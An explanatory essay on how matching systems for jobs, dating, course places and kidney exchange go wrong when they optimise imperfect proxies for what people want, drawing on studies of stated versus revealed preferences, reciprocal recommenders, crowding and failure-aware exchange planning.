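In the model of Kwa and colleagues, the result is no worse than a random pick when errors are independent. It can be worse only if the errors favour bad options. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which the least valuable options tend to have the largest errors in their favour, and optimising the score drives true value to its minimum. This could happen on a job site if the worst employers exaggerate the most.

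### When a proxy cannot be hacked

Skalse and colleagues call a proxy hackable if it reverses the true order of even one pair of options. By that definition, even the score with a correlation of 0.3 is hackable, although searching with it helps on average. They concede that the definition is strict, arguably too strict, and that a hackable proxy does not necessarily cause harm.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Laidlaw and colleagues, gives a less strict definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. It uses a reference policy, such as whatever the person would do without the optimiser, under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. The proxy is hackable if optimising it leaves the person worse off than the reference policy does. If the reference policy is a random pick, the score that correlated at 0.94 is hackable when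 the file is large, and the one that correlated at 0.3 is not. This test is more useful for someone deciding whether to use a matching system at all.

The strict definition is still valuable because an unhackable proxy needs no supervision. Such a proxy can leave something out, as the cleaning robot example shows. Skalse and colleagues suggest as a rough guide that omissions are safe if all the omitted details together matter less than any single stated one. This works when the stated criteria matter equally, but can fail when they don't. Suppose Odile values good pay at 3 points, a short commute at 2 and predictable hours at 1.5, and the form covers only pay and commute. The system ranks a job with only good pay above one with a short commute and predictable hours, though the second is worth more to her (3.5 points against 3).

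Wrong weights can cause reversals even when nothing is missing. For the cleaning robot, giving three rooms equal weight is safe if the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2. If they are worth 1, 1.5 and 3, the robot would clean the two lesser rooms instead of the one worth more than both combined.

An unhackable proxy is much harder to find when lotteries are involved, as in schemes that allocate places on courses partly at random. Suppose the proxy and a student agree on the best and the worst course. The proxy treats a third course as equal to a 60 percent chance of the best course and a 40 percent chance of the worst, but the student would trade it for a 40 percent chance of the best and a 60 percent chance of the worst. She therefore prefers a 50 percent chance of each to the third course, while the proxy ranks them the other way round. The proxy avoids every such reversal only if it values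 each course at the same odds as she does or treats all courses as equal. The impossibility result of Skalse and colleagues for agents that may adopt any policy rests on this reasoning.

They proved that useful unhackable proxies exist for finite lists without lotteries. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a condition of that theorem to require that the choices differ in more than one direction (formally, the records of how often each policy takes each action in each situation must not all lie on one line). If vacancies differed only in pay, a linear score could only rank them correctly, rank them backwards or treat them all alike. The theorem shows that a suitable simplified score exists for real vacancies, but the designer would have to know Odile's true preferences to recognise it.

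### Selecting options and producing them

A system that selects from a fixed list can do less damage than one that can have options made to order. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, unmentioned attributes fall to their minimum because the machine can trade them away. A job board can only choose among existing vacancies, so Odile's hours can be no less regular than those of the worst post on file. If predictable hours are unrelated to the score, the top-scoring post will on average have ordinary hours. If the correlation is −0.2, its hours are expected to be 0.31 standard deviations less predictable than average with ten vacancies, 0.65 with 1,000 and 0.95 with 516,776. That loss is real, but it grows slowly as the number of vacancies increases.

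Changing the options can also lead to what Manheim and Garrabrant call causal Goodhart, in which an intervention breaks the link between the measure and the goal. A site might notice that jobs with some home working get better commute grades and urge employers to tick the "hybrid" box. More jobs would then get good commute grades, but nobody's journey would be shorter. Their fourth variety, adversarial Goodhart, covers employers who adapt strategically.

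A system that seems only to select among options may also change those options over time. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a recommender whose suggestions alter what the user likes, and find that optimising its measure can become harmful even in this very simple setting. They argue that tests on a fixed data set cannot detect such effects. For example, if a job site tested a new ranking on last year's vacancies, it would be using posts that employers wrote for the old ranking, so the test could not show how employers would respond to the new one.

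## When people's stated criteria do not predict what they will choose or like

Odile left something out, but she did want the good pay and short commute she asked for. People can also be wrong about the criteria they state. Much of the evidence comes from dating sites, where members describe an ideal partner on a form and then choose whom to contact and whom to answer.

### What members of dating sites ask for and whom they choose

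Akehurst, Koprinska and colleagues (2012), in *Explicit and Implicit User Preferences in Online Dating*, studied 8,012 Sydney members of a large Australian dating site. Members could describe their ideal partner on 19 attributes, from age and height to religion and pets. They made contact by sending a ready-made message of interest, and the researchers counted a contact as successful if the recipient sent back a positive ready-made reply. In March 2010 these members had 115,868 contacts with people of the opposite sex, and about 40 percent succeeded.

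In 61.86 percent of the successful contacts, the other person did not meet the member's stated criteria. The researchers also tried predicting success whenever the other person met all of the criteria. They report that this was right 49.43 percent of the time, though their printed counts give 49.86 percent. Always predicting failure would have been right 59.78 percent of the time.

The 61.86 percent is less striking than it sounds, because most of the unsuccessful contacts also fell outside the criteria. Comparing success rates, which can be calculated from the same counts, is more useful.

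| Other person | Successful | Unsuccessful | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met every stated criterion | 17,775 | 29,263 | 37.8% |
| Missed at least one | 28,832 | 39,998 | 41.9% |

People who met all the criteria did slightly worse than people who did not, so the criteria were nearly useless for predicting success. The comparison with 59.78 percent makes them look a little worse than they were, because a rule that predicted success as often as the criteria did, but at random, would have been right only about 52 percent of the time.

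The strict definition of a match explains part of this. A person who failed a single criterion counted as a mismatch, whether the criterion was smoking or eye colour. Suppose a member states all 19 criteria and contacts only people who have an independent 95 percent chance of meeting each one. About 62 percent of her contacts would still be mismatches (1 − 0.95¹⁹), although she follows her criteria closely. The study also pooled members' sent and received messages. When a man writes to a woman who meets all his criteria, her reply depends on what she wants, which his form does not record.

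Akehurst and colleagues then trained a separate model for each of 3,881 members on the successes and failures of their contacts in February, and tested it on their contacts in March. These models were right 82.29 percent of the time, against 63.50 percent for always predicting failure. The improvement is large, but this test used a different group from the first. It included only members with at least three successes and three failures in February, who were more active and perhaps more predictable. A model fitted to one person can also do well by learning that he turns almost everyone down, which reveals little about his taste in partners.

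*Learning User Preferences in Online Dating*, an earlier study of Sydney members by the same research group (Pizzato, Chung and colleagues), found a much smaller difference. It looked at messages between people whom a recommender would have paired. When the recommender used stated criteria, 16.3 percent of these messages got a positive reply, compared with 17.0 percent when it used preferences inferred from past messages. The paper gives 14.1 percent as the average for all messages, but its table of test messages works out at 16.2 percent, which would leave the stated criteria with no real advantage. However, recommendations were most precise overall when candidates had to fit both the stated and the inferred preferences, so the stated criteria seem to have added something. Some criteria were too loose rather than wrong. For example, a member might ask for anyone aged 18 to 30 but write only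 to people between 24 and 27.

Data from the Chinese dating site Baihe allow a cleaner test because they compare each person's stated criteria with that person's own replies. *Who is Dating Whom* (Xia, Tu and colleagues, 2014) followed 200,000 new members for about eight weeks. About 55 percent of men's replies and more than 70 percent of women's went to senders who failed to meet at least one of the replier's stated criteria. Only 17.0 percent of men and 6.6 percent of women kept to their criteria in every reply.

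But the criteria did matter on Baihe. Senders who got no reply had missed a criterion more often than senders who got a reply, and the chance of a reply generally rose with the number of criteria the sender met. Members treated their criteria as preferences that other merits could outweigh. If the site had enforced them as hard filters, it would have removed more than half of the people its members chose to answer. Members most often overlooked age, location and height. They state age and height as ranges, so some of these senders may have been near misses, like the payroll job 45 minutes from Odile's home.

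The most dramatic claim is that under 1 percent of messages on the Australian dating site RSVP went to people who fit the sender's criteria. Woodley reports this in *Research Has Found That People's Date Preferences Don't Influence Who They Contact*, a trade-press article on *Preference versus choice in online dating* (2017), for which the behavioural economists Stephen Whyte and Benno Torgler analysed 219,013 contacts by RSVP members. The figure appears in neither the paper's abstract nor the university's announcement, Weaver's *Online daters ignore wish list when choosing a match* (2017), so it is best not to rely on it.

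Image's *Study*, a magazine article that draws on a report in The Times, says that two-thirds of the contacts between RSVP members matched at most one of seven criteria (hair colour, eye colour, body type, education, personality, politics and religion), and fewer than 10 percent matched four or more. WCCQ's *Study*, from a radio station, adds that about one in three matched none. The seven criteria did not include age and location, which members could search by. The low numbers show that people will write to someone with the wrong eye colour, but not that they ignore all their criteria. It would also help to know how many available members fit the criteria, because a brown-eyed, highly educated, religious conservative may be hard to find. Weaver reports Whyte's interpretation that people may settle for someone who is good enough instead of holding out for an exact match.

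### How much a match with one's ideals is worth

Contact data show whom people choose from a profile, but not whom they like after meeting. The largest study of liking is *A Worldwide Test of the Predictive Validity of Ideal Partner Preference Matching* (Eastwick, Sparks and colleagues, 2024), which had 10,358 participants in 43 countries. It is a registered report, for which researchers commit to a plan of analysis in advance. That was useful in a field where, as Eastwick and colleagues put it, researchers could cite studies for or against almost any view of the question.

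One cause of the confusion is that nearly everyone wants a partner who is kind and intelligent. Someone's happiness with such a partner may have nothing to do with the match to their ideals, because most people would like that partner. To correct for this, the researchers subtract the average rating for each trait from a participant's ideals and from the ratings of the partner. The remainders show how far the participant's ideals differ from other people's and how far the partner differs from other partners. The correlation between the two sets of remainders, across 35 traits, measures how well the partner fits that participant's particular ideals.

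A one standard deviation better fit between a partner and a person's stated ideals was associated with a 0.19 standard deviation more favourable evaluation of that partner. Adjusting for how well the partner matched the ideals that people generally share reduced the effect to 0.11. The researchers also tested single traits, for example whether a partner's sense of humour matters more to people who say they want a funny partner. The average effect in these tests was 0.04.

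Ideals predict liking, but not strongly. People adjusting their ideals to fit their current partner probably doesn't fully explain the result, because the effects were similar among those who had reported their ideals before the relationship began. Both men and women underestimated how much looks mattered to them, women more so. Men also underestimated how much earning potential mattered to them, while women overestimated it.

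Suppose a dating site ranked its members by how well they fit a user's ideals, and this score had a correlation of 0.19 with how much the user would like them. By the formula used above for vacancies, the user would like the top-scoring person out of 1,000 about 0.6 standard deviations more than the average member. That is a useful gain, but much smaller than the person's score would suggest. The calculation assumes that the correlation carries over from partners people know to strangers on a site, which may be optimistic.

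Some researchers think such correlations would look small even if people knew exactly what they wanted. Zhao, Sidari and colleagues (2024), in *Speed-Dating and Simulation Data Explain the Discrepancy Between Stated and Revealed Mate Preferences*, make this argument with data on 1,145 psychology students who went on three-minute dates. For four of nine traits (kindness, intelligence, confidence and creativity), students who called the trait more important gave it more weight when judging how attractive their dates were. The effects were small, and the students reported their ideals after the dates, which could have influenced their answers.

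The researchers' simulations suggest why the effects are small. When attraction depends on many independent traits, each stated preference can be only weakly related to the overall judgement. A simplified calculation gives the same result. Suppose attraction is the sum of k unrelated traits, each multiplied by the importance a person gives it, and that people follow their stated importances perfectly. Suppose also that all the traits have the same average importance, and that the standard deviation between people is a fraction c of that average. The expected effect for a single trait, measured in standard deviations as before, is then

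c / √(k(1 + c²)).

With c = 0.3, this gives 0.10 for nine traits and 0.05 for 35. The average of 0.04 that Eastwick and colleagues found is therefore compatible with people knowing their own preferences fairly well. The calculation cannot show that they do, because real traits overlap and nobody has measured c for all of them. But it means that small effects for single traits are weak evidence that people don't know their preferences.

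Zhao and colleagues also had trouble when they combined the traits into one measure, which should have helped. All four combined measures they tried, including the corrected one used in the worldwide study, appeared to show that stated preferences predicted attraction. But further tests, including shuffling the data to see what chance alone would produce, suggested that these associations were statistical artefacts. This is a reason to treat the worldwide study's 0.19 as uncertain, though it does not refute that result, which comes from a far larger sample and from people who knew each other better.

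Two smaller experiments that they review suggest that stated criteria may be better at ruling out poor options than at ranking decent ones. Sparks and colleagues sent people on an hour-long blind date and had them rate their partner on the traits they valued most and on the traits that another participant valued most. Their own criteria predicted attraction no better than the other participant's did. Li and colleagues had each participant meet people of low and medium social status, or of low and medium attractiveness, and found that stated preferences did predict the response. If so, a matching system can reasonably use criteria for a first, generous cut, but should rely on them less when ranking the remaining options.

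### Not knowing, not being able to say, and misreporting

When someone's choices contradict their form, it matters why, because each cause needs a different repair.

Some people don't know what they want. Pizzato and colleagues give the example of a member who asks for a tall partner even though height is not particularly important to her. The women in the worldwide study who overestimated how much they cared about earnings were probably sincere too, and Odile might have left a question about working hours blank. More careful wording on the form would not have helped any of them much, because they had no better answer to give.

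Others know what they want but cannot express it on the form. Scientific American's *Tips for Successful Dating in a Digital World* points out that a profile can show someone's education, but people can judge rapport and sexual chemistry only face to face. The type of question can also be an obstacle. Zhao and colleagues distinguish how important a trait is to someone from how much of it they want. Someone looking for an introvert cannot sensibly answer "How important is extraversion?", though she could easily mark the level she prefers. On the Sydney site, members could tick the body types they liked but not indicate how much they liked each one.

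Misreporting is a separate problem, in which people know their preference and could express it but enter something else. They may misread a scale, type a number carelessly, or be embarrassed. *Mate Preferences*, an analysis of choices on a dating site, found that stated preferences about a partner's race are particularly unreliable. Applicants who rank schools or hospital residencies also make reporting errors.

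Contact data cannot separate these causes. Even when the form is accurate, a member may write to someone outside her criteria because nobody who meets them is available or because she is choosing badly that evening. Such bad choices are one danger of relying on behaviour instead of stated criteria. A better way to find reporting errors is to ask the same person about the same options in two ways and check whether the answers agree.

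### Students who put numbers on courses

In *Can Market Participants Report Their Preferences Accurately (Enough)?* (2022), Eric Budish and Judd Kessler tested a new system for allocating course places with business students at the Wharton School in Philadelphia. The system became known as Course Match. Each student scores every course by how much she values it, and can add or subtract points for particular pairs of courses, such as two that overlap. The software adds these numbers to value each possible schedule. It then gives all students roughly equal budgets of artificial money and looks for course prices at which demand approximately fits the number of seats. Each student gets the schedule with the highest reported value that she can afford.

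Course Match takes these numbers literally, so a student who enters them wrongly can miss out on a schedule she would have preferred. Budish and Kessler had 132 MBA students report their values for 25 courses and then choose between pairs of five-course schedules. In about 16 percent of the comparisons, the student chose the schedule that was worth less by the numbers she had entered.

On the whole, the system worked despite these errors. Students preferred the schedules it gave them to those from the auction Wharton was using, and they were less likely to envy another student's schedule. The experiment helped persuade the school to adopt the system. But the mistakes did harm the results. Students also found it harder to report how much they preferred one course to another than which one they preferred.

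In an invented example, a student enters 90 for Finance, 65 for Marketing, 60 for Negotiation and 30 for Statistics. The software values Finance with Statistics at 120 and Marketing with Negotiation at 125, so it picks the second pair. But she likes Finance more than her number indicated, and should have entered 100. The first pair is then worth 130 to her, so she got the wrong schedule even though she ranked all four courses correctly.

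*Machine Learning-Powered Course Allocation* (Soumalias, Zamanlooy and colleagues, 2022) adds a step to correct such errors. Students fill in the usual form, which a machine-learning model uses as a first estimate of their preferences. Each student then chooses between two schedules, and the model uses the answer to revise its estimate and select the next pair. After ten comparisons per student, the average value students got from their schedules was 7 to 11 percent higher than under Course Match, and the value for the worst-off student was 17 to 29 percent higher.

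The students in this test were simulated, with preferences and mistakes modelled on real data. Some simulation is hard to avoid, because nobody can compare a real student's schedule with her true values without knowing them. The size of the gain therefore depends on how closely the simulated mistakes resemble real ones. The larger improvement for students with the worst schedules is plausible, though, since they probably include those whose forms contained the worst errors.

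Ten questions are enough only because the form has already given a rough description of what someone wants, which the answers can correct. Each answer has two possible outcomes, so ten answers can distinguish at most 1,024 cases, while 25 courses allow 53,130 five-course schedules. Ranking the 25 courses from scratch would take at least 84 comparisons in the worst case.

### Comparison questions

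A comparison helps because people can often choose between two concrete options when they can't put a number on what they want. Suppose a job site already knows that a vacancy is in the right occupation and needs to find out how much Odile cares about her commute relative to her pay. Let w be the weight on the commute and 1 − w the weight on pay. The site shows her two posts. One has a full grade of 1 for pay and 0.4 for its commute, and the other has 0.7 for pay and 1 for its commute. The second has the higher score only if

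0.7(1 − w) + w > (1 − w) + 0.4w,

which means that w must be greater than one third. If she picks the second post, the site can rule out every smaller weight.

The site should now ask a question whose answer it cannot predict. A choice between a post graded 1 for pay and 0.7 for commute and one graded 0.4 for pay and 1 for commute would divide the remaining range of w at two thirds. If Odile chooses the better-paid post this time, her two choices will have narrowed w to between one third and two thirds, and she will not have had to decide what a weight of 0.45 means. Asking her to choose between a well-paid post nearby and a badly paid one far away would not have narrowed the range, because the first is better at any weight.

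People misclick and change their minds, so a site should not rule out weights completely after one answer. It can treat each answer as making some weights less likely, so that later answers can correct a mistake.

A greater danger is that the site may misinterpret a good answer. Suppose it shows Odile the full advertisements for a shift-work post 35 minutes away and a post with office hours 45 minutes away, and she picks the second because of its hours. If the site has no field for hours, it records only the difference in commute, and may infer that she likes travelling or that she clicked the wrong button. Comparison questions can correct the weights on attributes in the system's model, but an attribute missing from the model will distort what the system learns. These questions also do little for someone who is embarrassed by a preference and may hide it here as well.

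### Critiquing

In a critiquing system, the user responds to a suggestion by saying how it should change, such as "like this but cheaper" or, in Odile's case, "like this but with office hours". The system keeps only the options that improve on the suggestion in the way requested and shows the one that is otherwise most similar to it. The user can accept that option or ask for another change.

This is particularly useful for people who don't know what they want until they see something wrong. Odile, for example, would notice evening shifts in an advertisement straight away. By naming the fault, she also gives the site a reason it would have to infer if she only chose between two posts. She doesn't need to weight every attribute, because she is only asked about the one that bothers her.

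A literal system can still get a critique wrong. If a buyer looking at a laptop for 35,000 hryvnias asks for something cheaper, an otherwise identical model at 34,990 meets the request. Designers can require a noticeable difference, say 10 percent, or ask how much the buyer wants to save. The words "like this" can also be misread. A buyer who liked the laptop for its weight will not be happy with a cheaper one that has the same screen and processor but weighs a kilogram more. It helps if the system shows what would get worse as well as what would improve, for instance that the next model costs 4,000 hryvnias less but weighs 200 grams more. If the buyer then rejects it, her refusal is some evidence of how much she cares about weight.

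The starting point also matters, because each critique leads to a similar option. Someone who begins with a mediocre suggestion may improve it step by step and stop at something acceptable without seeing a very different option that is better. Starting with several dissimilar options reduces this risk. For Odile, the first page might include a payroll post at a school and a part-time post in the next town, along with the top results.

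Both methods take effort, which people are more willing to make when choosing a job or a term's courses than when choosing a pair of socks. The methods also need information about the options. If Odile asks for office hours and none of the advertisements mentions working hours, the site will have to ask the employers.

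## When the other side has to accept

Even a form that captured everything Odile wants would not show whether an employer would hire her. A site that ranks vacancies only by how well they suit her can fill her list with jobs she has almost no chance of getting, and each failed application wastes her time and brings another rejection. The best evidence on the size of this problem comes from the French public employment service, where Bied and colleagues compared a score based on job seekers' stated criteria with a score that predicts hiring, first on past records and then in two randomised trials.

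### Two scores for the same vacancies

The criteria score uses the service's own weights. The desired occupation and the fit between the job seeker's skills and the job count for 0.332 each, the distance she is willing to travel for 0.1 and her minimum wage for 0.066. Her diploma, working hours, driving licence, languages and experience count for 0.033 each, and the type and length of contract for 0.003. A job that pays less than her minimum and is temporary when she wants a permanent one can therefore still score 0.93 out of 1 if it meets her other criteria.

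Nearly half of the weight goes to the employer's requirements, such as skills and diplomas, so the score reflects more than the job seeker's wishes. But many applicants may meet the same requirements, and the score doesn't account for how many do or whom the employer usually picks.

The rival score comes from a model trained on records of hires in the Rhône-Alpes region in 2019. Training adjusts the model so that the job each person got tends to score higher than other vacancies. The model also uses information that the criteria score leaves out, such as the text of the advertisement, the size of the firm and the number of recent applications. In weeks that the researchers held back from training, the job a person got was among the model's top 100 about 57 percent of the time, compared with about 5 percent for the criteria score. Choosing new weights for the same criteria to predict hiring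 raised the criteria score's result, but not beyond 20 percent, so poor weights explain only part of the gap.

The two scores favour very different jobs. Among 60,299 people looking for work in transport and logistics, the vacancy that best fit a person's criteria ranked on average 4,403rd out of 18,873 by hiring score, and the vacancy with the best hiring score ranked 2,027th by criteria. Extreme cases inflate these averages, and the medians are 3,093rd and 381st. The best vacancy by criteria is typically in the top sixth by hiring score, better than a random pick but far from the best available.

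The median chance that an application would succeed was 0.02 for the vacancy at the top of the criteria ranking and 0.06 for the one at the top of the hiring ranking. At those rates, a person would need about 35 applications for an even chance of getting a job using the criteria ranking, and about 12 using the hiring ranking.

Ranking jobs by hiring chance alone has the opposite fault of neglecting the job seeker's criteria. In *Designing labor market recommender systems*, Alfonso Naya, Bied and colleagues (2021) found that if the same job seekers followed such a ranking, the fit with their criteria would fall by an average of 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. The recommended jobs often paid less than the person's minimum, offered the wrong kind of contract or made little use of their skills. Women, experienced workers and people who could not travel far lost the most.

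The researchers also tried multiplying the two scores together. By the averages in their tables, this kept about four-fifths of the gain in hiring chance and caused less than a fifth of the loss in fit. Apparently, most people can find a vacancy that also suits them near the top of their hiring ranking.

### How job seekers responded

For the first trial, in March 2022, Bied and colleagues emailed a random sample of job seekers, and 18,947 of them opened a personal list of ten vacancies. The researchers chose at random which of five methods produced each list. All five started from a pool of vacancies that ranked highly on at least one of the scores. Three then discarded the vacancies with the lowest hiring scores and ranked the rest by criteria.

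| How the list was made | Average rating (out of 10) | Vacancies clicked | Vacancies applied for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria only | 4.17 | 4.2% | 0.46% |
| Discard lowest quarter by hiring score, rank rest by criteria | 4.26 | 4.4% | 0.49% |
| Discard lowest half, rank rest by criteria | 4.41 | 4.9% | 0.52% |
| Discard lowest three-quarters, rank rest by criteria | 4.38 | 4.6% | 0.51% |
| Hiring score only | 4.32 | 4.7% | 0.53% |

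The criteria-only lists did worst on every measure. The half-and-half mix got the best ratings and the most clicks, but its lead over the hiring-only lists was small enough to be due to chance. The trial is therefore better evidence that criteria alone are not enough than that this mix is best. The differences in applications were also too small to be conclusive.

People gave lower ratings to jobs that fit their own criteria better. One likely reason is that every hire in the training data needed the worker's consent as well as the employer's. A model that predicts hires therefore learns something about which jobs people want, including preferences for features that no form asks about.

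For the second trial, in June 2023, the researchers added new algorithms. One predicts whether a job seeker will apply. Another predicts hiring, as before, but also considers how well the vacancy meets each stated criterion and how likely the person is to apply. Among the 30,973 participants, the application rate with either algorithm was roughly double the rate with criteria-only lists. The exact ratio is uncertain because the paper's tables give the criteria-only rate as 0.15 percent in one analysis and 0.31 percent in another. Average ratings rose from 4.9 to 5.6 with the new hiring algorithm and to 5.7 with the application algorithm.

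The researchers also tried an equal mix of the new hiring algorithm and the criteria score. It got slightly lower ratings and fewer applications than the new algorithm alone, although these differences could be due to chance. The new algorithm already used the stated criteria to make its predictions, so ranking by them again could add little.

### What a vacancy is worth to a job seeker

Clicks and applications show what people respond to, but not how much a list helps them. To compare how much the lists help, Bied and colleagues used a model of job search to derive a value for each vacancy. In the model, a person reads an advertisement and applies if the job is good enough to make applying worthwhile. The lower the chance of getting the job, the better the job has to be, because applying takes effort and rejection hurts.

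Let d be the amount by which a typical person like her would find the job better than that minimum. Her actual gain is d plus a random element, which stands for personal tastes that the data do not record. The model assumes that this element follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve much like the normal one. In suitable units, her chance of applying is then

a = eᵈ / (1 + eᵈ),

and her average gain, counting zero whenever she does not apply, is ln(1 + eᵈ). Since 1 − a = 1/(1 + eᵈ), the average gain equals −ln(1 − a). She receives it only if the employer hires her, which happens with probability p when she applies. The value of showing her the vacancy is therefore

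value = p × [−ln(1 − a)].

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that Odile will apply for one payroll post, and a 2 percent chance that she will get it if she does. The post's value is 0.02 × 0.105 = 0.0021. For a second post, there is a 5 percent chance that she will apply and a 6 percent chance that she will get it if she does, so its value is 0.06 × 0.051 = 0.0031. A site that ranked posts by expected applications would put the first one on top, though the second one's value is almost 50 percent higher.

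When people seldom apply, −ln(1 − a) is almost the same as a, so the value is close to p × a, the chance that the person both applies and gets the job. The two measures differ for very attractive jobs. A job with a = 0.9 and p = 0.02 leads to fewer hires than one with a = 0.5 and p = 0.04 (0.018 against 0.020), but its value is higher (0.046 against 0.028) because a job that almost everyone would apply for usually exceeds their minimum by a wide margin. In the French trials, fewer than one recommendation in 100 led to an application, so the difference hardly mattered.

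By this measure, the criteria-only lists in the second trial achieved about 24 percent of the value of the best possible lists. The application algorithm achieved 83 percent and the new hiring algorithm about 90 percent.

These percentages depend on the model's definition of welfare. The model assumes that job seekers know their chances and apply only when it is worthwhile. If Odile applied for the shift-work post because the advertisement did not mention its hours, the index would count her application as evidence that the post was good for her. Any method that infers welfare from behaviour carries this risk. The researchers also had to estimate p and a from the algorithms' scores and only 1,752 applications, few of which led to a job.

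Every participant in the trials received recommendations, so the results cannot show whether any of the lists helped people find work sooner than no list at all. The first trial produced only three hires. In the second, roughly one recommendation in 10,000 led to a hire, which was too few to tell most of the algorithms apart.

The trials also used a simplified version of the service's criteria score. The full version adds strict exclusions. When the researchers tried it in 2023, it gave 15.4 percent of job seekers no vacancies and 49 percent fewer than ten, so they left it out of the main comparison. The trials therefore do not measure how well the service's own lists perform.

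### Scoring both sides

Researchers call a recommender reciprocal if it considers both parties' interest. The French index does so by combining the worker's chance of applying with the employer's chance of hiring. On a dating site, the software can often estimate both people's interest from the same kind of data.

Pizzato and colleagues do this with past messages. In their example, Bob has written to ten people, of whom nine were women, three were aged 20 to 24 and one was slim. Alice is a slim woman of 23, so her score for Bob is the average of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1, or 0.43. By the same method, Bob's score for Alice is 0.72. The system combines the two with a harmonic mean:

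2 / (1/0.43 + 1/0.72) = 0.54.

The harmonic mean of two scores is never more than twice the lower one. A pair who score 0.9 and 0.1 get 0.18. An ordinary average would give them 0.5, the same as a pair who score 0.5 each, and would send many people to candidates who are unlikely to answer.

If the scores were true and independent probabilities of acceptance, multiplying them would be better than taking their harmonic mean, because the product is the chance that both people say yes. A pair with probabilities of 1 and 0.3 will match 30 percent of the time and a pair with 0.5 and 0.5 only 25 percent, but the harmonic mean ranks the second pair higher (0.5 against 0.46).

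Pizzato and colleagues' scores are not probabilities. Gender counts for no more than body type, so if a woman has written only to men, another woman of the right age and build would still score fairly high as a match for her. The system therefore filters out unsuitable candidates before it ranks the rest. The harmonic mean is a sensible safeguard when nobody knows how scores translate into replies, but a site with good records of replies could estimate the probabilities and multiply them. Their study compared sources of information about preferences, not ways of combining two people's scores, so it does not show how much the reciprocal ranking helped.

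### Crowding

Good estimates for each pair can still produce bad advice if the site gives the same advice to many people, because an employer with one post can hire only one of them.

Alfonso Naya and colleagues simulated what would happen if each transport and logistics job seeker applied for the vacancy they had the highest predicted chance of getting. There were about three job seekers for every vacancy, but these recommendations covered fewer than 10 percent of the vacancies. The median job seeker had 229 rivals for the same post.

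The researchers then corrected each person's chance for this competition. They assumed that an employer considers candidates in order of predicted chance and stops once it hires someone, so a person can get the job only if everyone ranked higher has failed. If each candidate has a 5.6 percent chance, one higher-ranked rival lowers the next person's chance only to 5.3 percent, but ninety, about the median in the simulation, lower it to 0.03 percent. Overall, the correction cut the median chance from 5.6 percent to below 0.1 percent.

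The remedy is to choose everyone's recommendations together. Suppose Odile has a 50 percent chance of getting a payroll post at a hospital and a 40 percent chance at a school. Another clerk, Karim, has a 60 percent chance at the hospital and a 10 percent chance at the school. A site that advises them separately sends both to the hospital, which considers Karim first. Odile's chance there falls to 20 percent (0.4 × 0.5), and the expected number of hires is 0.8. If the site sends Odile to the school instead, her chance is 40 percent and the expected number of hires rises to 1.

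To make recommendations to thousands of people, Alfonso Naya and colleagues use optimal transport, a mathematical method for assigning one large group to another. They look for the plan with the highest total chance of success among those that give every vacancy an equal share of the recommendations. The plan can split a person's share among several vacancies. When the researchers sent each person to the vacancy with the largest share, the median number of rivals fell to 29. Compared with separate advice, the median chance of success was slightly lower before accounting for competition (4.9 percent instead of 5.6) but far higher afterward, at 2.4 percent.

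They also tried drawing each person's vacancy at random in proportion to the shares. This spread people more evenly and left the median job seeker with three rivals, but it sent many people to jobs they were unlikely to get even without rivals. The most even distribution was therefore not the best, as the median chance of getting the job after competition was 1.1 percent.

The simulation assumes that everyone gets one recommendation and follows it, which probably exaggerates the crowding. The trials by Bied and colleagues ranked vacancies separately for each person and did not account for crowding, so the value index may overstate how much job seekers would gain if the whole service adopted the new algorithms. Job seekers may also resist a coordinated plan, because it can send them to a vacancy where their chances look lower than elsewhere.

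### Kidney exchange

Kidney exchange, a centralised scheme, had a similar problem. Some patients have a relative or friend who is willing to donate a kidney but is not compatible with them. Two such pairs can swap donors if each donor is compatible with the other patient. Software searches the pool for swaps, usually to plan as many transplants as possible or to find the set with the highest total weight under rules that doctors have agreed. Acceptance here depends less on preferences than on medical tests, illness and whether the donor goes through with the operation.

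*Failure-Aware Kidney Exchange* (Dickerson, Procaccia and Sandholm, 2019) reports that 93 percent of the matches planned by the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS) kidney exchange in the United States between October 2010 and November 2012 never led to a transplant. In 44 percent, the match itself failed, for example because a final laboratory test showed that the patient and donor were incompatible, or because the patient had received a kidney elsewhere. The other 49 percent did not go ahead because they depended on a match that had failed. *Kidney Exchange with Inhomogeneous Edge Existence Uncertainty* (2020) cites a later UNOS estimate of about 85 percent.

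If one transplant in a swap is impossible, the whole swap is cancelled, because surgeons perform all the transplants at the same time so that no donor can back out after their own partner has received a kidney. If each transplant in a swap among k pairs has an independent chance q of going ahead, the expected number of transplants is k × qᵏ. Dickerson and colleagues put q at about 0.3, based on the laboratory tests alone. A two-way swap then yields 0.18 transplants on average, and a three-way swap only 0.08. An objective that counts planned transplants ranks the three-way swap higher, but that swap yields more transplants on average only when q is above two-thirds.

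Chains are less fragile. They start with a donor who has no partner in need of a kidney, and the transplants can take place one after another until one fails. The expected number of transplants for a chain of k patients is q + q² + … + qᵏ. But the later patients in a long chain have little chance of a transplant, so adding them makes the plan look better than it is.

Suppose one unpaired donor can start a chain of five patients. A second can give a kidney either to a sixth patient or to the third patient in the chain. The largest plan uses the full chain and gives the second kidney to the sixth patient. It includes six transplants, but with q = 0.3 the expected number is 0.73. If the first chain instead ends after two patients and the second donor starts a new one at the third, the plan includes only five transplants, but the expected number rises to 0.81 because the last three patients no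 longer depend on the first two operations. Dickerson and colleagues prove that in large random pools of hard-to-match patients, with high probability, some plan has more expected transplants than every largest plan, by a margin that grows in proportion to the size of the pool.

They also tested the idea on data from 161 real UNOS match runs, with simulated failures. When every transplant had a 70 percent chance of failing, choosing the plan with the most expected transplants raised the average number of transplants per run from 0.52 to 0.67. When a quarter of the transplants were likely to succeed and the rest were very likely to fail, the average rose from 0.51 to 1.89. The larger gain is possible only if the software has information on which transplants are likely to succeed.

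*Scalable Robust Kidney Exchange* (2018) objects that nobody knows these probabilities precisely and that the method is sensitive to them. Tests by Dickerson and colleagues partly answer this objection. When all transplants had the same failure rate, a rough estimate did little harm as long as it fell on the correct side of about one-third, above which two-way swaps are better than three-way ones. Errors about individual transplants could matter more. *Scalable Robust Kidney Exchange* proposes planning for the worst case instead, with a limit on how many transplants are assumed to fail. Without a tight limit, this can be too cautious, since the worst case is often that every transplant fails.

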